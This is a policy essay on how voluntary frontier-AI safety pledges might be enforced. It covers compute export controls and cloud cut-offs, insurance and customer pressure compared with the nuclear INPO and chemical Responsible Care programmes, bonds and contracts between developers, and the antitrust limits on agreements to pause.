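Despite these leaks, the controls seem to have greatly limited how much computing power Chinese developers have. According to Epoch AI, China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time, and Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese developers who say a shortage of chips is a main constraint.

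The effect on the models themselves is much smaller. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year, but that the United States would keep far more computing power for using AI across its economy. Anthropic says that Chinese developers also narrow the gap by training on answers harvested from American models. A developer outside the pledge could do the same if its suppliers cut it off, so the cutoff may limit how widely it can offer a model more than how capable that model is.

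Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains from tighter export controls on chips. It credits the controls with the American lead and blames loopholes for how small that lead is, which makes its argument hard to disprove. Chinese developers also have less money, which may explain part of the lead, and nobody can observe how they would have done with free access to American chips.

#### Substitution

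Cutting off a buyer's chip supply gives it a reason to make its own chips, and Huawei is the main company trying to do this for China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

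Together these chips match about 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has two and a half times the performance of an H100.

DeepSeek plans to rely more on Huawei. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre. If each chip matched a 910C, the site would have the computing power of about 122,000 H100s, or about a tenth of Colossus 2. Yet Anthropic, citing US government and media reports, says that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that Chinese developers can train on Chinese chips at a higher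 cost, but will prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

China will probably not close the gap soon. Huawei is expected to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. High-bandwidth memory is a particular bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The controls on chip-making machines therefore do much the same job as the Montreal Protocol's rules against helping outsiders build CFC factories.

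The US government can also undo this penalty, and developers would take it less seriously if they thought Washington might trade it away. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

### Which developers a cloud cut-off would reach

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading American developers had at the end of 2025. The table adds what would happen if all the large US cloud companies refused to serve a developer. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because both share chips with the rest of their parent companies.

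| Developer | Equivalent number of H100s | Where it gets them | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Severe |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon, and since 2026 from SpaceX | Severe |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Its parent company owns them | None |
| Meta | About 1 million | Mostly owns them, but has begun renting too | Limited |
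| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its parent company owns most of them | Slight |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | Own them, and some rent more abroad | Limited |

A cut-off would therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, but both have already signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code, the White House Accord and the Paris Call. It would do much less harm to Meta, which rejected the EU code, or to DeepSeek, which has signed neither that code nor the Seoul commitments. This limits the threat's usefulness for recruiting companies that have not joined.

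Enforcement by suppliers could still help keep signatories in. In the ten-developer example, keeping all ten in the coalition requires a penalty of at least 2.5 units for leaving, and losing most of its computing power would be a far larger penalty for a developer. If Anthropic's suppliers had made their contracts conditional on Anthropic keeping its original pause commitment, the commitment would have been much harder to drop.

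All the large suppliers would have to take part, because a developer refused by some could turn to others. Data-centre owners outside the top five held 29 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. Most of the capacity outside the top five already had users, but a developer with enough money could outbid some of those users.

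Anthropic is also becoming harder to cut off. Forlini describes software that moves Anthropic's work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. In September 2026 Anthropic began signing leases for its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Having its own data centres protects a developer from cloud companies but not from chip makers, because the data centres need new chips every few years. If Nvidia or TSMC refused to supply a developer, the harm would take longer to appear than if a cloud company closed its account, but the developer would find it harder to escape.

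### What suppliers stand to lose

A supplier that turns away a frontier developer may lose a very large contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX earned 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, its losses would depend on who else wanted the chips. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that supply was tight and rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year, so a provider could probably have found another tenant quickly. In a glut, the provider would be left with idle chips and large debts. A supplier's threat to cut off a developer is therefore most credible while computing power is scarce.

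Epoch AI notes that four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so losing one would cost Nvidia 10 to 13 per cent of that revenue on average. Google and Amazon already design their own chips, and large customers would probably rely more on such chips if Nvidia refused to sell. Nvidia would lose less by selling to cloud companies on condition that they turn away developers outside the pledge, but the cloud companies would then bear the cost.

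The cloud companies have conflicting interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of Anthropic. They might overlook a broken promise because they would lose money on their investments if they crippled Anthropic, but they could also gain from its troubles as competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from what it orders. Even a justified cut-off by Google would look like an attack on a rival, and excluded developers would have good reason to distrust any supplier acting as judge.

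Whether a supplier has signed a pledge is weak evidence of whether it would enforce one. Nvidia signed the White House Accord but can still sell to everyone. Microsoft and Amazon could enforce a pledge even though they did not sign the Accord.

Suppliers acting separately would also undermine one another's refusals to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have paid about 70 per cent more for computing before the bill exceeded its revenue. A developer in a similar position, cut off by most suppliers, could tempt one of the others with a high price, at least for a while. If the suppliers agreed to refuse together, they would risk breaking the law on group boycotts.

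A government could solve both problems by requiring every supplier under its control to refuse developers that don't meet a published standard. No supplier would then lose business to a domestic competitor or have to judge its own rivals. The requirement would work much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol did. It would also reach Google DeepMind and xAI if it covered the chips a company uses itself as well as those it rents out.

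### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed by five-sixths each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,800 in two years and fewer than 500 in three. A developer could easily hide an order that small among those of ordinary cloud customers, or train the model on a small stock of smuggled or Chinese chips.

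MIRI acknowledges this problem but expects that a country with little computing power would need "many years of research" to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Anthropic adds that better methods multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it. A developer with ten times as many chips can use the same improvements and run more experiments to find the next one.

Whether that reply is enough depends on the danger. If the main fear is that an outsider will overtake careful developers, denying it chips can work for as long as the gap in computing power lasts. If the fear is that an outsider will reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, staying ahead of it is not enough. Withholding chips then gives signatories and governments time to prepare defences, though less of it as training gets cheaper.

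## Insurers and customers as enforcers: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

A compute provider loses revenue when it turns a developer away. An insurer can gain by turning away a careless developer, because it would have to pay for that developer's accidents. Customers lose little by switching to a rival if its models are about as good. Insurers and customers could therefore penalise developers outside the pledge at less loss to themselves than a cloud company could, if they have a reason to care which developers are careful and can tell which ones are.

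Two older safety programmes show how much those conditions matter. US nuclear operators inspect one another and their insurer reads the results, while the US chemical industry ran its own programme for more than a decade without independent audits or any real penalty.

### Nuclear power: inspections that an insurer reads

The operators of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Another accident could have turned the public against every plant, so each operator had reason to care how the others ran theirs. Every company licensed to run a commercial US reactor has belonged to INPO ever since. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a publication of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes INPO's own account of how it works:

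1. INPO and its members write standards covering 15 areas of a plant's performance. These often go beyond what the law requires.
2. About every two years, a team visits each plant. Full peer reviews, with 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller visits. The teams include staff from other operators, and they watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.
3. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive.
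4. If a company does not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive approaches its chief executive and then its board. INPO can finally suspend its membership.

INPO keeps its reports confidential but sends them to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, which means it is owned by its policyholders. A bad report can raise a company's insurance rates. Because the policyholders share losses, each benefits when NEIL is strict with the others. If 20 equal members shared a $1 billion loss, for example, each would bear $50 million.

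NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Federal rules require operators to have such insurance, and a company that NEIL rejected would have few other places to get it. The blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, but this is untested because no operator has left INPO.

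INPO has no legal authority over its members, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC has that authority, and INPO makes sure the NRC learns of any violation that an operator fails to report. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

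#### The record and its limits

INPO reports that the typical US plant can now supply more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accident rates are close to record lows. These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator is a member, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Federal regulation and better equipment could explain part of the improvement.

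The system has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of its reactor vessel. GAO called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay the shutdown needed for an inspection. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the regulator, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants, though spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs.

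In 1984 an NRC team examined how well Davis-Besse managed its operations, maintenance and training. After equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system, the NRC decided that its inspectors should examine the hardware too. The White House Accord seems to envisage AI auditors who check only a developer's procedures, and they could likewise miss a dangerous model.

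Self-regulation can also lead a regulator to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut its management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar ones. By 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's were not public, so the public learned less.

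### Responsible Care: a pledge without sanctions

The chemical industry also feared for its collective reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls later found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

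The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose by how much. They also assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

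King and Lenox tested whether this changed anything, using the emissions reports that US law requires from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same part of the industry.

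Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. Members improved no faster than outsiders. In some tests they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress without doing more than its rivals.

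King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record gains the same membership as a careful one, so outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. The Seoul commitments carry a similar risk, because companies that never published a framework remained on the list of signatories.

#### Pollution and accidents

Later research found worse results for pollution and better ones for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the study were cutting pollution by 4 per cent a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

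Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. With a different statistical method, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

Both results can be right. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. A programme that shares good practice can help companies do what is already in their interest, but gives them little reason to bear a cost for their neighbours. An AI pledge without penalties might therefore do more to protect model weights from theft than to reduce the danger of a model helping a stranger make a weapon.

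#### Outside certification

The association tried peer review in 1996, but outsiders still found companies hard to check. In 1992 a campaign group had telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about their policies, and only about 19 answered them all. When it repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to share the information that the programme required. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor and renew it every three years (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

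Certification appears to have made little difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compares 1,136 plants before and after the change and finds no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

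One reason may be that the auditors check policies and procedures. The American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* describes a test of whether these meet the programme's specification, so a company with well-organised procedures can pass despite high emissions. Another reason may be that government regulation had largely caught up with the programme's requirements by 2002, so certification had less to add.

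### What the contrast can show

| | INPO | Responsible Care until 2004 | Responsible Care from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All US nuclear operators | A minority of chemical companies, including most of the largest | The same association's members |
| Who checks | Teams from INPO and other operators | Each company, with peer review from 1996 | Independent auditors |
| What they check | Management and how the plant actually runs | Progress in adopting the codes | Management systems |
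| Who else acts on the results | Insurer and, in serious cases, regulator | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone |
| Evidence of an effect | Better performance, but no comparison group | No faster cut in pollution, fewer accidents | No detectable further effect |

King and Lenox lean toward crediting INPO's success to the insurer and regulator behind it, but they list other differences that may also have helped. INPO had far fewer members to watch, and regulation limited competition between utilities, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival.

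King later concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). The certification studies suggest that outside checks achieve little if nobody acts on the results.

Frontier AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few, and a serious accident at one could damage them all. But they compete much more fiercely, and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like the NRC's to license and close nuclear plants. An AI version of INPO would therefore lack some of the conditions that may have made INPO work.

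### How an insurer could favour signatories

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance makes companies more careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the answer but did not fund the research.

Insurance can easily make companies less careful, because a company that will not pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurers can counter this moral hazard by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, making cover depend on safety practices, or having the policyholder pay part of each loss. Trout argues that the benefits of insurance outweigh the moral hazard only when something was already making companies too careless and insurers are able and motivated to correct it.

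The clearest reason for an AI developer to be careless is that it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. A precaution that costs $400 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $250 million, so the company would skip it. If the company had to insure against the full $200 billion, at a premium equal to the expected harm, the precaution would cut that premium by $1 billion and be worth taking.

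An insurer could apply the same logic to a pledge. In the ten-developer example, suppose insurance cost outsiders 4 units and signatories 1. The difference of 3 is more than the 2.5 that a developer saves by staying out, so a developer would do better by joining. But this works only if developers have to buy insurance. If insurance were optional and four others had joined, a fifth developer would net 0.5 by joining and buying insurance, but 4 by staying out and not buying it.

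Competition between insurers could also weaken the penalty. Insurers make money by predicting claims, so they care whether a developer has signed only if signatories cause fewer accidents. If a non-signatory were just as safe, a rival insurer could offer it the same lower price. That would be reasonable, since the aim is to change conduct, but it means that a pledge that barely changed conduct would earn its signatories no discount. Insurers may also underprice a risk to win business or accept superficial checks as proof of safety.

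Trout does not expect the market to solve this by itself. The article recommends a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual like the nuclear industry's. The law would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want to know how the others tested their models.

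The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI than it looks. NEIL insures a utility's own property and the cost of replacing lost electricity. In 1991, the companies that insured utilities against claims by the public did not receive INPO's reports. A damaged reactor harms both its owner and the public, so an insurer that protects the owner also helps to protect the public. But an attack carried out with a model's help may leave the developer's data centres undamaged, so an AI mutual would have to cover harm to the public, which is much harder to estimate. An insurer would also charge too little for the risk of a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the insurer before it paid.

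#### What insurers offer

Insurers have so far shown more interest in avoiding AI risks than in policing them. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. These exclusions apply no matter who developed the model or how carefully, so they give developers no reason to join a pledge.

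Developers can buy some insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was lower. Even $300 million would pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage that OpenAI's framework counts as severe. An insurer with so little at stake has little reason to supervise a developer closely.

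Trout's employer comes closer to basing prices on certification. It insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and ties the cover to an audit against its own safety standard. The arrangement mostly deals with everyday failures, such as an agent leaking a customer's data, rather than the catastrophes for which Trout thinks insurance could do the most good.

### What business customers ask for

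Businesses often require suppliers to hold security certificates, and some now ask for one on AI. The main international standard, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, and Microsoft has asked some of its AI suppliers for it. Like Responsible Care certification, ISO 42001 certification concerns management and does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

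Such requirements can spread good practices beyond a pledge's members. Responsible Care's codes required companies to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. That may be one reason outsiders kept up with members, although King and Lenox could not test this directly.

Customers mainly want protection from harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data or invent figures. But if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, the bank suffers no more than a company that never bought the model. The bank's contract is also too small to change what the developer does. If it provides 0.01 per cent of the developer's revenue, switching to a safer but weaker model would leave the bank with a weaker model and barely reduce the danger. Customers therefore face the same free-rider problem as the developers.

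Customers react quickly when they fear losing a service, as Anthropic's did after the Pentagon moved to exclude the company. A government that awarded contracts only to pledge members might therefore influence private buyers too, if they thought developers outside the pledge risked further restrictions.

### Consumers and investors

Individual users know even less about safety than businesses do. They can see when a chatbot refuses a question, but not how well the developer guards the model's weights or what its tests for dangerous abilities found. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, and AI users have no comparable figures.

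The largest boycott of 2026 shows that users do respond to a company's political and military ties. The QuitGPT campaign was already urging people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political ties, and it grew rapidly after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on February 27. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

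Many users were evidently willing to switch on principle, and switching was easy. But even a fourfold rise in daily uninstalls can involve a tiny share of users. If one user in a thousand normally leaves each day, four in a thousand would have left that day. The users were also reacting to a public quarrel over military use. Four days earlier, Anthropic, the company they rewarded, had dropped its commitment to pause dangerous development.

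#### The statement against Anthropic

Campaigners tried to make that change matter to investors. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and staff while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement.

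The unusually wide range of signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos. People who disagree so widely about how dangerous AI is can hardly have shared a view of what a safe company would do. Some signatories also run their own AI companies. The charge that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges is also doubtful, since the company had explained the change publicly.

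The statement did not stop the share sale. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reports that the company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each and that the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 per cent above that price by December 4.

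Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether investors believed the critics. Anthropic had no public share price before the statement, so the later prices can't be compared with earlier ones. Investors had also known about the weakened commitment since February. Even if the statement had convinced them that the chance of a disaster destroying the company was one percentage point higher, that would have justified a fall of about 83 cents in an $83 share, which would be impossible to pick out among such large daily movements.

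A share price also reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If racing is profitable and most of the harm would fall on other people, taking risks can raise a company's share price, so an investor who fully agrees with the statement could still buy the shares.

Criticism may hurt Anthropic more in other ways. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, and Anthropic has reason to care because it recruits staff partly through its reputation for caution. But this pressure falls mainly on developers that claim to be safe. The statement singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although it also describes Anthropic's rivals as being in the same race. A rival that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking its word, and may decide it is wiser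 not to sign anything.

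## Binding contracts between developers and the limits set by antitrust law

A court can force a developer to keep a promise that is part of a contract, which public criticism can't do. Treaty models assume that no court has this power over states. Developers are companies, so they could turn a safety pledge into a contract and let a judge or an arbitrator enforce it. However, a contract in which competitors agree to slow down, or to withhold supplies from a company that hasn't signed, may break antitrust law.

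### Bonds and conditional signatures

A contract could make a signatory pay damages to the others if it broke its promise. It could give inspectors the right to examine training records and treat a refusal as a breach. It could also require two years' notice of withdrawal, whereas a bank could leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with a week's notice.

The simplest protection against leaving is a bond, which each signatory deposits with a neutral third party and forfeits if it breaks the contract. In the ten-developer example, a member of a full coalition gains 2.5 units by leaving, so a bond of more than 2.5 would keep it in. With leakage, the bond would have to exceed 4.3. The bond must also be larger if developers can cheat secretly. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, a developer that cheats forfeits half its bond on average, so the bond must exceed 5 to outweigh a gain of 2.5.

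A bond gives an outsider no reason to sign. If four developers have joined, a fifth still gets 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, and it has no deposit to lose. The bond may even discourage it from joining, because signing would then mean giving up the freedom to leave.

A minimum participation clause narrows this gap, because the developer whose signature brings the contract into force would otherwise get nothing. If no developer takes the precaution without a contract, the payoffs depend on the threshold:

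| Signatures required | Each signatory's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

With a threshold of six, four of the ten developers can stay out and do better than those that signed, so all ten may wait for others to go first. A threshold of ten prevents free riding but gives every developer a veto, and one that saw little benefit in the precaution would use it.

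An ordinary developer might refuse too, if it expected the others to renegotiate. Parties to a contract can usually change it if they all agree. Nine developers facing one holdout could lower the threshold to nine and get 5.5 each instead of nothing, while the holdout would get 9. The developers could give an outside body a veto over such changes, but using it would punish one company by blocking a worthwhile agreement among the other nine.

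### What a court could enforce

Judges need to know what a company promised. They could do little with the word "should" in the White House Accord. Even "will" wouldn't be enough if companies promised to adopt "adequate" safeguards, since each side could find experts to support its reading of "adequate". A promise not to begin a training run above a stated size until an outside evaluator has reported is much easier to enforce, but dangerous models may fall below that size as training gets cheaper.

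Even after a clear breach, the other signatories would struggle to prove their losses, because those losses consist of a slightly higher chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. A contract can avoid this problem by fixing the sum in advance, but American courts will not enforce a sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. In the example, a developer that drops the precaution gains 2.5 units, while the other nine lose 1 unit each, so full compensation would be 9 units. A bond of 3 units would exceed the developer's gain and still pass the courts' test, though real developers would need some evidence for their estimate of the harm.

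Most victims of an AI disaster would not be parties to the contract. If a skipped precaution caused 9 units of harm to the other signatories and 900 to the public, ordinary contract damages would cover at most the 9. The signatories could name a public body to sue on the public's behalf and receive any forfeited bonds. The contract could also require that body's consent for cancellation, so that the signatories could not simply cancel it and take their money back if they all decided they would rather race.

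Contracts with developers in other countries are harder to enforce. An American court could order a Chinese developer to pay, but collecting the money might be impossible if the company had few assets outside China. Arbitration would help, because China, the United States and more than 160 other countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. A bond held in a neutral country would be safer still, because nobody would need to collect the money from the developer.

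Governments can also override a contract. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, protects a company from damages if obeying an order under the Act causes it to break a contract. A bond would therefore do little to stop a government that wanted a signatory to race.

### Agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too.

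Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause by its developer, which notifies the others. They stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, found that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

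1. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
2. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still halts another's work.
3. If the companies promise one another to pause, a court might treat the promise as a per se illegal limit on output.

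The terms that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove that an agreement exists. Antitrust law thus threatens the main advantage of a contract, which is that courts can enforce it. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that is itself an antitrust violation, so a developer that left an illegal pause might get its bond back.

#### Safety as a defence

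In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was beneficial, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful in its own market.

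Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. That distinction is imperfect, since a badly designed bridge also kills strangers. A stronger distinction may be that the engineers banned bidding on every project, however safe, while a test-based pause would stop only models that had failed. Neither argument would prevent years of litigation. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

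The first such lawsuit came on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in a federal court in California. The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

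*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". After Amodei called for an antitrust waiver, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

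The plaintiffs may fail to prove any agreement, because talking about safety and publicly agreeing that a slowdown would be wise are weaker evidence than a signed contract. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even preliminary talks, and a contract with bonds would prove that an agreement existed.

### Refusing to supply outsiders

Penalties on outsiders raise a separate legal problem, because competitors that jointly refuse to deal with someone may be organising an illegal boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The guild also audited its members and fined those that broke the rules.

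The boycott worked as an inducement and had most of the features that economists recommend for a pledge, but the Supreme Court upheld an order to end it. The guild argued that copying was wrongful. The Court held that even if it was, private companies were not entitled to set up their own system of rules and punishments. By the same reasoning, chip makers that jointly cut off an unsafe developer could not defend themselves simply by showing that it was unsafe.

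The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court ruled that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed to compete. Otherwise, judges should apply the rule of reason.

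The penalties that carry the least antitrust risk are therefore those that hurt outsiders least. Members of a pledge could probably exclude outsiders from a shared library of safety tests if those outsiders could write their own. Denying them advanced chips would be riskier, because chips are much closer to something a developer needs to compete, but it is also the penalty most likely to persuade a large developer to join.

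Antitrust law gives a supplier much more freedom when it decides on its own whom to serve. One cloud company could require its customers to follow a published safety standard, and a rival could independently do the same. They would face greater antitrust risk if they discussed the policy first or if each adopted it on condition that the other did. But without some assurance that its rival would adopt the policy, each company would fear losing customers.

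### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how the Union works prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them automatically void. The European Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Unlike the Sherman Act, the article contains an express exemption, for which an agreement must meet four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
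- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Its restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and defend that judgment if someone challenges it. A 1999 decision gives careful developers some hope. Manufacturers with over 90 per cent of the European washing-machine market had agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The European Commission approved the agreement, estimating that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. However, the manufacturers could still compete to sell better machines, whereas a pause in frontier AI development would keep the best products off the market.

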